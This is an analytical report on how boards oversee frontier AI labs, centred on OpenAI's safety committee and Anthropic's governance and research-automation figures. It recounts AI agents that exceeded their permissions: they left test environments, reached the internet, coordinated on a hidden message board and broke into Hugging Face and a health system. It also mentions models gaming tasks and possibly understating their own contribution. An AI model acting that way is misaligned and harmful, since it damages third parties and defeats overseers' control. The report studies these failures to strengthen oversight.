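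### How the committee began

OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, six months after Altman's return. Its members included four directors: Bret Taylor, who chaired it, Altman, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. Five of OpenAI's technical and safety leaders also belonged to it. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and give its recommendations to the full board. Altman was therefore helping to assess his own management, advised by experts who worked for him.

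That September, OpenAI made the SSC a permanent committee of outside directors. Altman and Taylor left it, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, as did Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of US Cyber Command who had joined OpenAI's board and the committee that June. D'Angelo was the only member who had sat on the board that dismissed Altman, so he had seen how hard it was to check what a chief executive told the directors. He also runs Quora, whose chatbot service is a major OpenAI customer, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by two advocacy groups that had opposed much of OpenAI's restructuring.

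OpenAI said in September 2024 that company leaders would brief the SSC on the safety evaluations of major releases. The committee would also get regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models and on how released models behaved in use. Executives still prepared these briefings after Altman left the committee, though he no longer helped judge them.

Much of what the executives know comes from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which is made up of OpenAI's own safety leaders. The SAG assesses what models can do and whether the safeguards are good enough, and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for models with dangerous capabilities, the leadership then decides, and the SSC can review the decision and demand reports. A test result would normally pass from the staff who ran the test to the SAG, then to the executives,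 and finally to the SSC.

### What the October 2025 agreements let it see

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring, and both asked for commitments in return. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the fullest public statement of the committee's powers:

- the SSC oversees the "safety and security processes and practices" of the Foundation and the companies it controls, in both the development and the deployment of models;
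- a contract between the Foundation and the business gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security;
- the SSC can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk limits.

When the committee or the business's directors decide a safety question, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.

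The SSC remains a committee of the Foundation. Its chair may not be a director of the business, but he can attend all meetings of the business's board and its committees as an observer. He receives everything the business regularly shares with its directors, and anything else it gives them about AI safety and security. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted the commitment more briefly, as "all director information regarding safety and security".

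Under either wording, Kolter has the right to see what the directors see. He would therefore be able to tell if an executive gave the business's board a frank safety report and the SSC a vague one, but the right doesn't help if the executive withholds the finding from both. As an observer, he doesn't have a director's right to inspect the business's records, but his three colleagues from 2024 do, because they sit on both boards.

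A less noticed clause could help the SSC learn more about unreleased models. The business must supply the Foundation, without charge, with the employees, models and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission, which can include "advanced research". If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could, for example, borrow two engineers from the business to test an unreleased model for the SSC. Executives would then no longer choose which results the committee saw, though the engineers would still have their careers at the business to consider.

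Under the clause, any access to research must protect the value of OpenAI's intellectual property, which gives executives grounds to argue over the details. The Foundation's whole board, not the SSC, makes the final decision. According to Not For Private Gain, nine of that board's ten directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of the business in the summer of 2026. The contract that puts the clause into effect is not public.

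The attorneys general tried to reduce this overlap a little. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a commitment that within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the SSC's chair, would not sit on the business's board. California secured the same commitment and arranged for its staff to meet senior people from the business every quarter and members of another Foundation committee twice a year, but the memorandum doesn't provide for regular meetings with the SSC.

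### Kolter's testimony

Shortly after the agreements, O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, reported that Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. On 12 May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Kolter said under oath that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back.

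This is the best public evidence that the SSC does more than approve what executives put before it. Part-time directors who repeatedly ask for more data have presumably read the first set closely enough to find it inadequate. Kolter had some reason to describe his own committee favourably at a trial where OpenAI was a defendant, but his claim was specific and he made it on oath. It is harder to tell why executives didn't push back. They may have respected the committee's judgement, or the delays may have been short enough that they didn't much mind. Nobody has said publicly which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee.

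The testimony also shows why requests for information are effective before a release. Suppose OpenAI plans to launch a model on 1 June, and on 20 May the SSC asks for test results that take three weeks to produce. The launch can't happen before 10 June, and the sooner the executives answer, the sooner they can launch. Now suppose the SSC makes the same request about a model that is for internal use only and that researchers have been using since March. The researchers can keep using it, and the executives lose nothing by taking three months to answer. To have the same influence, the committee would have to order the researchers to stop using the model until the results arrived.

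### Training and internal deployment

It is unclear whether the SSC could give such an order. Its oversight extends beyond releases, because the memorandum refers to "model development and deployment", and development includes training. The phrase also doesn't limit deployment to public products. But the memorandum explicitly lets the committee halt only releases.

The committee's approval right might fill the gap, because letting an unreleased model run experiments inside the company could well be an action "relating to safety and security", which the SSC would have to approve. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained how it interprets those words. It is therefore unclear whether the committee regularly uses a veto over internal deployment or whether nobody at the company thinks the veto applies.

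OpenAI's own rules don't settle the question. Its Preparedness Framework applies to models that the company uses only internally. In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California and European law, and Not For Private Gain says that this one applies largely to models released outside the company. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the two documents together describe OpenAI's practices, and that the Preparedness Framework can go further than the law requires. The rules on internal use therefore depend more on the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI can change as it likes. That framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, and its description of the board is out of date.

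A later post, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, covers research, internal deployment and public release. It says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and that the SSC oversees them. This is the clearest sign that the committee's remit includes training and internal deployment. However, "may" lets staff or executives choose which determinations are reviewed, and the SSC could oversee the process without hearing about each result. Under this rule, a model could go into internal use without anyone telling a director.

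The Preparedness Framework addresses internal acceleration by including a model's ability to improve AI among the dangers that OpenAI tracks. A model reaches the "high" level if it helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as if each had a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the "critical" level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

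An SSC member could use these definitions to ask which level each internal model had reached, and on what evidence. That would be much harder to answer vaguely than a question about how research was going. But the levels are far apart. Research going three times as fast as in 2024 would still fall well short of the test based on speed. Even a fivefold speed-up would pass that test only after lasting for months, and by then the faster research might already have produced the next model.

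### Staff and new members

Kolter and his colleagues have other jobs, so they can check only a small part of what they receive unless they have help. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain, to which Calvin contributed, had found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to oversee the business. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March, mostly for grants and general operations, and had no chief executive.

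Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the business was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about whether the Foundation had its own safety researchers, so he may not have meant to play down the committee. It also makes sense to keep safety research in the business, where the models and most of the experts are. But this means the committee depends on employees of the company it oversees for nearly all its technical work.

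The Preparedness team, which did part of that work, may no longer exist. Early in 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reported that OpenAI had filled the post of head of Preparedness, and Altman said that he and Scandinaro would make changes across the company. In August, the press reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team. The people who tested models for dangerous capabilities may have moved to other teams, and the SAG continued to exist. But a committee member who used to know whom to ask about a test result might now have to find out who, if anyone, had taken over that test.

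Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC in September 2026, and he also attends the business's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. He was a researcher at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government on technology. His appointment appears to give the Foundation the second separate director that the attorneys general had asked for, about seven weeks before the deadline.

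In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) worries mainly about internal acceleration. OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, and he thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years. He believes the six months after full automation could bring more progress in algorithms than almost the whole of the past decade. His subjective estimate of the risk of a catastrophic loss of control is 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years. He does not think that OpenAI or its competitors are on track to make the risk acceptable.

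A director with these views will ask about research speed without a tip from an engineer, and he should be able to tell a good measurement from a poor one. Adams and Ferreira's model suggests that executives have more reason to confide in Christiano than in most directors, because he can give them useful advice about the research. It also suggests a reason for them to tell him less, because he has said publicly that developers should slow down if necessary, and they may expect him to intervene if they tell him about a big jump in capability. His statement cited only public evidence, so it does not show what the committee knew about OpenAI's research when he joined.

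### Who knew what before the attack on Hugging Face

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August 2026. Its admissions that staff saw warnings are strong evidence, because the company had no reason to invent them, but nobody outside OpenAI can easily check its account of what leaders did not know.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew |
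|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training runs began leaving one another messages on an improvised message board | Nobody, as far as the report shows |
| 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an internal team saw the message board and some of the internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity | Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and its message board; on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
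| 4–6 July | Agents' activity put an internal service out of action, and OpenAI rebuilt it | Responders found an administrator-level break-in; leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations | The staff who restarted them |
| 8–13 July | Agents left their test environment again, and broke into Hugging Face from 11 July | Apparently nobody |
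| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI staff got in touch as customers, unaware that the company's own agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to stop the evaluation | Responders linked the agents to Hugging Face on 20 July; executives then received regular reports |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed the incident | The public |

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, by Metz and Stone, reports that once the attack was under way, the agents did much of the work within 13 hours. No board could have reacted in that time, so a report to the SSC could have made a difference only if it had come earlier. There was time for one, because the late-May observations came about six and a half weeks before the agents broke into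 Hugging Face, and the on-call decision came two weeks before.

Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about it on 5 and 6 July, when they were deciding how to repair the damage. They rebuilt the service, which wiped the board, and the agents created a new one within days. Metz and Stone wrote that OpenAI "knew as far back as late May" that its models were reaching the internet. One team did know, but that does not show that any executive knew, let alone a director.

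### When the committee heard

The first public sign that the SSC knew about the attack dates from 21 July. Not For Private Gain, citing OpenAI's announcement of that day, states that the committee would oversee the investigation. Shah (2026) reported in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* that a company spokesperson repeated this the following week. If the announcement included that statement when it was first published, executives told at least some of the committee within about a day of discovering that OpenAI's agents were responsible. That was quick, but Hugging Face had already made the attack public and reported it to the police, so OpenAI could not have kept its agents' role quiet for long.

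No public record shows whether or when anyone told the committee about the events of late May, 27 June or early July. The technical report describes the SSC's oversight role but gives no dates for it. Not For Private Gain also could not establish whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures. It asked OpenAI to answer in its first annual report on its mission, which the October agreements require the company to publish.

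OpenAI also learned in August that its agents had gained access to the system of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The SSC was already overseeing the Hugging Face investigation by then, so executives are unlikely to have thought the subject too minor for the committee. It is unclear when they told the committee about the Medicare access.

Even a committee that watched every release closely could have missed the model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI described as an internal research prototype that it did not intend to release. The SSC had no launch to delay and no final review at which to ask for more data. It might have asked about the prototype in a general discussion of research, but a member would first have had to know that it existed.

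### What executives withheld and what they had not noticed

The known facts better fit a failure to notice the attack than a decision to conceal it. From 8 to 19 July, nobody at OpenAI seems to have known that its agents were attacking another company. OpenAI has software that monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it acknowledged that this software "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The attack itself was lost at the first of the four places where a finding can be lost on its way to the board, because nobody was measuring.

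The warnings in May and June were lost at the second. Staff saw them but either did not pass them up or passed them to people who did not see why they mattered. One employee told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while", as Not For Private Gain notes. If so, staff may have become used to agents misbehaving in small ways and stopped treating each new case as notable. OpenAI says models often look for unintended ways to score well on a task. Staff who expected this might well have seen an agent searching the internet for a missing file as an ordinary nuisance.

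The on-call decision of 27 June is easier to defend than it now looks. The evaluation tested how well agents could hack, so staff expected suspicious activity. A part-time committee should not hear about every odd alert from such a test, for the same reason that executives don't report every fast result from a new model. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

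The break-in that responders found on 5 July, by contrast, was serious enough for them to take an internal service offline. They had evidence that someone had gained administrator-level control of the service, which agents were using. The next day OpenAI reported a security problem to the service's outside supplier, but it has not said whether it also told the SSC. If it did not, the supplier knew more about the weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment than the directors responsible for safety did. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed a day later, and a committee that knew about the break-in could at least have asked what had changed.

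*The New York Times* reported in September 2026 that two employees had warned top executives by email, months before the attack, that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing (summary reproduced in Marcus, 2026, *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*). The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on schedule. They had heard about a weakness in the safeguards, though not about agents that had already exploited it. The SSC would have wanted to know about the complaint, but nobody has reported whether the executives told the committee.

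OpenAI has an interest in the more innocent explanation, because overlooking a warning is less damaging to its executives than hiding one. OpenAI also wrote the technical report itself, though outside advisers checked some of the main findings. Internal emails or testimony could still change this account, as they did for the events of 2023.

For a director, though, an honest failure of this kind is in some ways harder to deal with than a dishonest executive. In 2023 the outside directors could ask other executives whether Altman's statements were true. In early July 2026, if an SSC member had asked the leaders responsible for incident response about messages between agents, they would have given her a sincere but wrong answer. To learn about the message board, she would have had to ask the on-call staff or read their records from 27 June.

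### Faster alarms

Under rules OpenAI described in August, monitoring software should raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, it goes to the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The rules cover training, evaluations and some internal use, so they apply even to models that OpenAI never plans to release.

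The company tested the new system on its records of the July attack. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that the system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. A system improved with a particular failure in mind ought to catch that failure, so this test is weak evidence that it would catch a different one. A new incident in September was better evidence. When a model in training reached the internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

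OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after the September incident. It resumed in October with the models cut off from the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Published accounts do not specify whether the committee asked for the pause, approved it or heard about it afterwards. Also in October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, addressed a letter directly to the committee, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

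The new alarms alert staff to problems much faster, but the step from staff to directors has changed less. The technical report sets out a four-part plan for handling misbehaving models that covers which behaviour staff must escalate, how they should escalate it, which teams take part, and who can decide to stop or restart the work. The plan does not mention telling the SSC. The company may have a separate, unpublished rule for that, and executives are unlikely to withhold the next serious incident from directors so soon after the Hugging Face attack.

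A written rule would still be easy to adopt. It could require whoever opens a security incident above a certain severity to notify the SSC's chair the same day, without first asking an executive. Under such a rule, Kolter would probably have heard about the break-in of 5 July six days before the agents got into Hugging Face. He might still not have heard about the agents seen on the internet in late May, because the team that saw them does not seem to have considered it an emergency.

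## Anthropic's directors, trustees and published measures of research automation

Anthropic's directors depend on executives for news of unreleased systems much as OpenAI's SSC does, but Anthropic differs from OpenAI in two ways that could help them. Trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic elect some of the directors and receive their own briefings. Anthropic also publishes figures on how much of its research its AI system, Claude, carries out. These figures could give directors a starting point, though they give very different impressions of the company.

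### How the Trust elects directors

The trustees form the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to balance its public mission against investors' interest in profit. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it has five members, and their power to choose directors would grow in stages until they chose most of the board. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) described the trustees as experts in AI and ethics in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The three worked on the Trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, so their account is a friendly one. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz sees the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The Trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health.

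Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees became a majority of the board when the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed the board's seven seats in early October 2026. The Trust could fill four, but one of those was vacant, so its appointees held only three of the six filled seats. They were Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The other three directors were chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

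If those six directors split evenly, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote. The three Trust directors could have proposed a standing order for quarterly reports on every internal model, and he could have defeated it. Any one of the three could still have demanded the records under section 220(d) without the others.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed a registration statement, the document that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. After the sale, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust will be able to elect and remove the directors in most of the authorised seats. The seven co-founders will together hold a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. Each founder will have one vote on how to use that share, according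 to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so the two Amodeis will not be able to decide alone.

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. Trustees who lost confidence in him would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them with others who agreed.

Shareholders may be able to overturn the Trust itself. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* made this criticism before the filing, and complained that Anthropic had not published the details. The Trust's governing agreement was still private in October 2026, according to loops. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive a class of shares with votes on a few matters. In 2023, OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign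 before the board agreed to reinstate Altman. In a similar dispute, Anthropic's staff would have some formal votes, and they too might know their chief executive much better than they know the trustees.

If the company that holds the founders' share has fewer than three founders in it for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels both the founders' share and the employees' shares, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. If research speeds up in the next year or two, the founders will probably still be in charge.

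Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee made up of Narasimhan and Liddell, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The Trust elected both. Neither comes from AI research, though Narasimhan has overseen the development of more than 35 medicines and presumably knows how to question a trial result. He is used to a regulator deciding what a drug trial must measure, but no regulator does this for the speed of AI research, so the committee has to decide what to ask for. Daniela Amodei chairs the full board, so an executive leads the body that supervises her and her brother. Hastings is the lead independent director, whom other outside directors would usually approach if they doubted the chair.

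### What directors and trustees receive under Anthropic's policy

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's set of rules for dealing with dangerous capabilities. The company rewrote it in February 2026 and amended it three times by the end of May. It now publishes Risk Reports, which estimate the risks from its deployed models and explain why it has decided to continue developing and deploying them. The policy gives the board and the Trust several roles, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* and the change log of Anthropic (2026) describe them:

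- both must approve a Risk Report if Anthropic's decision to go ahead rests partly on "marginal risk", the argument that its model adds little to the danger from other companies' models;
- executives must brief the Trust regularly;
- the Trust can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and must approve the reviewers whom Anthropic selects.

A separate rule requires an independent review when a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic judges that it has significantly redacted the report. GovAI calls the "highly capable" threshold a very high bar.

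The company's executives control most of these triggers. They choose whether to rely on marginal risk, and they would not need the special approval if they argued that the model was safe enough by itself. The company also judges how capable the model is and how heavily it has redacted the report. The Trust's power to request a review, which Anthropic added in April, is more useful because the trustees can act on their own suspicions. The reviewers would still begin with the company's own report, so the trustees would do well to pick people who will ask for the underlying test results.

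Trustees need the briefings more than directors do, because they cannot use section 220(d) and the Trust's rights as a shareholder are much narrower than a director's. Their right to be briefed comes from a policy that the company can amend, and Anthropic put four versions of it into force between February and May 2026. Version 2.0, from October 2024, required the board to consult the Trust before approving changes to the policy, which is a weaker safeguard than a trustee veto.

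The policy also covers employees' complaints that Anthropic has broken its own rules. Version 2.0 required the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, to tell the board regularly about serious cases and overall trends. In early 2026 the company expanded the channels for complaints and gave staff a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Under an older procedure, complaints went to the Responsible Scaling Officer by default, and an employee who distrusted him could send one to the board instead. Daniela Amodei handled complaints sent to the board, which might not have reassured employees complaining about executives, since she was also the company's president.

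However, a faster research programme breaks no rule, so an engineer who noticed that projects were taking half as long would have nothing to report unless Anthropic had made a false claim about the change or passed a threshold without taking the steps it had promised.

### The threshold for faster research

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for internal acceleration, which is met if AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers were unsure whether this meant doubling overall progress in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in capabilities. This threshold is harder to reach, because researchers who get twice as much done may still have to wait for computing time.

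Executives decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. In February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version then in force, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A board told only the conclusion would not have known about this difficulty.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a technical report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Opus 5.5. In it, the company reported finding no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card also included an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times. An executive could truthfully report only the first finding to directors, but most directors would want to know that the company might be halfway to a doubling.

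### What the published figures count

Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that public tests of AI models cannot show how much the models speed up AI development, and that only evidence from inside the developers can. It published some of that evidence in the paper, reporting that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged into its software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

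That figure is easy to understand and fairly easy to check, but it is a poor measure of speed. A model can write a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write before. Code also has to pass review, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review had become the bottleneck. If writing code takes 30 percent of a project's time and AI makes it instant, the project is at most about 1.4 times as fast.

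The R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic introduced as a prototype in September 2026, covers more of the research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company built it from internal work records, such as documents and Slack messages. Anthropic rated the work on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", which Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes as completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

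Claude led less than 1 percent of the work Anthropic measured in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. It led or collaborated on more than 90 percent. None of the measured work had reached AL5.

At AL4, where Claude "leads", a person still sets the task and oversees the work. A director could easily misread the word in a board paper to mean that Claude chooses the company's research direction. AL4 is still a significant change from AL3, because a researcher who no longer has to direct each step can supervise several agents at once. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

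The index measures who does the work, which is only loosely related to how fast the work gets done. Suppose a team completes 74 tasks a month, none of them led by AI, and then gives agents 26 more that it would otherwise have skipped. The AI-led share rises from zero to 26 percent, but output rises by only 35 percent, or less if the extra tasks were the least valuable. If the agents instead took over 26 tasks that had been holding everything else up, the index would show the same share, but research might be going much faster.

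Anthropic acknowledged using its own models as raters. This is reasonable, since reading that many messages by hand would be impractical, but it means Claude is helping to grade Claude's contribution. The ratings might overstate AI's contribution where a researcher did the hard thinking offline and left no record of it. A model could also understate its own contribution to avoid attention. A rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent is probably too big to be a rating error, but rating error might explain a later move from 26 to 30 percent. Having people re-rate a random sample each quarter, without seeing the model's ratings, would show how reliable those ratings are.

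After introducing its Claude Mythos Preview model earlier in 2026, Anthropic also reported that its employees were about four times as productive, and estimated that doubling overall progress would need a gain roughly ten times larger, or about fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this conversion. Redwood guesses that overall progress would double if AI let researchers work about five times as fast. The two sides may mean different things by productivity, since an employee can finish four times as many tasks without finishing the important ones any sooner. A director who is told "four times" has to know which conversion to use, because a doubling could be close on Redwood's but is a long way off on Anthropic's.

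The latest estimate comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and had access to Anthropic's internal data. It found in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Mowshowitz puts the range of uncertainty at about 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase.

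The estimate depends heavily on models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz writes that, judging by released models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument no longer works when the unreleased models are included. An outside director who followed every public test score could have concluded in good faith that nothing unusual was happening.

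### How the same company looks in different board papers

Dario Amodei said in September that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since the summer. The same month, Anthropic said in its system card that it had found no sustained doubling attributable to AI. An executive could write a truthful board paper based on either statement, or on one of the figures above.

| Sentence in the board paper | What a director might conclude | What she should ask |
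|---|---|---|
| Claude writes over 80 percent of our merged code | AI does nearly all the research | How much of a project is coding, and who reviews it? |
| Claude leads 26 percent of our R&D, and none of it is fully autonomous | People are firmly in control | How fast is the share rising, and is the work getting done sooner? |
| AI has not caused a sustained doubling of progress | Nothing needs to change yet | What is the best estimate, and how uncertain is it? |
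| AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer | The company may need to slow down | By what measure, and at which companies? |
| We develop AI about twice as fast as a year ago | The threshold has been crossed | How much of the increase is due to AI? |

Most of these statements are compatible. Writing code is one part of research, so Claude can write 80 percent of the code while leading 26 percent of the work. Amodei's remark includes no number and concerns AI in general, so it could be true even if Anthropic's own research had barely sped up.

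METR's doubling and the system card can both be right, though they are harder to reconcile. Suppose Anthropic's best model used to gain 10 points a year on some capability index and now gains 20. If AI is responsible for 6 of the extra 10 points, the company would gain 14 a year without it, so AI has made progress about 1.4 times as fast (20/14), even though the yearly gain has doubled. The other 4 points might come from more staff or computing power. The factor would be 1.3 if AI accounted for half of the extra points and 2 if it accounted for all of them. The system card's estimate of at least 1.5 fits within that range.

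Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, by contrast thinks that Anthropic appears to have crossed its threshold already, according to a quotation in Mowshowitz. One reason she could be right is that the policy compares today's progress with 2018 to 2024, while METR compared it with a later period. If AI was already advancing faster by 2025 than in those earlier years, a doubling of the pace since then is more than a doubling by the policy's standard. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised a company report on where it stood against the policy.

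Directors need to know that this argument exists, even if they don't have to settle it. If the board paper contains only the company's finding, they will think the question is closed. Anthropic also redacted much of METR's published report, including some of the findings that mattered most to the report's conclusions about risk. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Neither reason applies to Anthropic's own directors, who should ask for the full version.

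Executives at Anthropic may be willing to tell directors that research is speeding up. Mowshowitz reads the share-offering document as making "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, the core of the business plan, with a warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. In a strategy paper, a 26 percent share would therefore be good news. The more likely problem is that one executive presents the speed-up to the board as a business success, the board reads in the safety paper that no threshold has been crossed, and nobody compares the two papers.

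### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It used the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. Ghaffary noted in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI's post also discussed the training it had paused after the Hugging Face attack.

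Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours, so the agents were less independent than the word "intern" suggests. That figure excludes failed tasks. For example, if agents attempted 100 tasks and succeeded at 70, with help on 40 of those, they would have completed 30 without help. A board paper could accurately report a 70 percent success rate, but a researcher who wanted to leave the agents unsupervised would care more about the 30 tasks they completed alone.

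OpenAI's claim can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 26 percent, because OpenAI described the hardest kind of task its system could do, while Anthropic estimated how much of its ordinary work AI was leading. A company might have an excellent AI research intern that few of its staff use, or it might give agents a quarter of its work because that quarter is easy. A director at either company would therefore learn very little from these announcements about which was ahead.

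### The figures a director would need

Five measures, reported every quarter with the same definitions, could give a board a reasonable picture of how much AI is speeding up the company's own research.

| Figure | Definition | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Models in internal use | Every model that staff or agents are using, with the date they started, its latest test results and whether anyone has tested it for dangerous abilities | Internal auditors, using computing logs |
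| Rate of progress | The yearly gain in the company's best score on a fixed set of tests, counting unreleased models, compared with a fixed earlier period | Outside evaluators who can see the scores |
| AI's contribution | The rate of progress divided by the rate the company would expect without AI's help, given as a range | Outside evaluators who can interview researchers and examine trials |
| Unaided work | The share of all tasks given to agents, including failures, that they finish correctly without human help, sorted by length of task | Internal auditors, by re-rating a random sample |
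| Human review | The share of agents' code and experiments that a person examines before anyone relies on them | Internal auditors, using review records |

The list of models comes first in the table because leaving out a model can make every other figure misleading. OpenAI's prototype in the Hugging Face attack would have been on such a list even though the company never planned to release it.

AI's contribution is the figure closest to Anthropic's threshold and the hardest to estimate, because nobody can observe how fast the company would have moved without AI. Randomised trials would help estimate it for individual tasks, but converting their results into overall progress involves the same guesswork that Anthropic and Redwood disagree about. A range of 1.2 to 2 is more useful to a board than a single figure of 1.5 that hides the uncertainty. Directors should also worry if the range widens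 each quarter.

Human review belongs on the list because people may check less of the work as agents do more of it. Mint reported that Anthropic's monitoring software examined more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A second system flagged around 100,000 records of agents' activity each week and passed about 50 to humans, so a person saw only about one in 2,000 of the flagged records. That might be a sensible use of people's time if the software chooses well, but directors should know the ratio and ask how often someone checks a random sample of the other flagged records.

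Executives could object that researchers will work towards the figures once the board watches them. An employee who knows that work an agent does unaided counts in the team's favour may avoid correcting the agent. This is a good reason for not tying executives' bonuses to the figures and for letting auditors choose the samples. According to Raj, Anthropic has said that it wants outside evaluators to monitor its key metrics, so it presumably accepts that its own staff should not be the only ones to check them.

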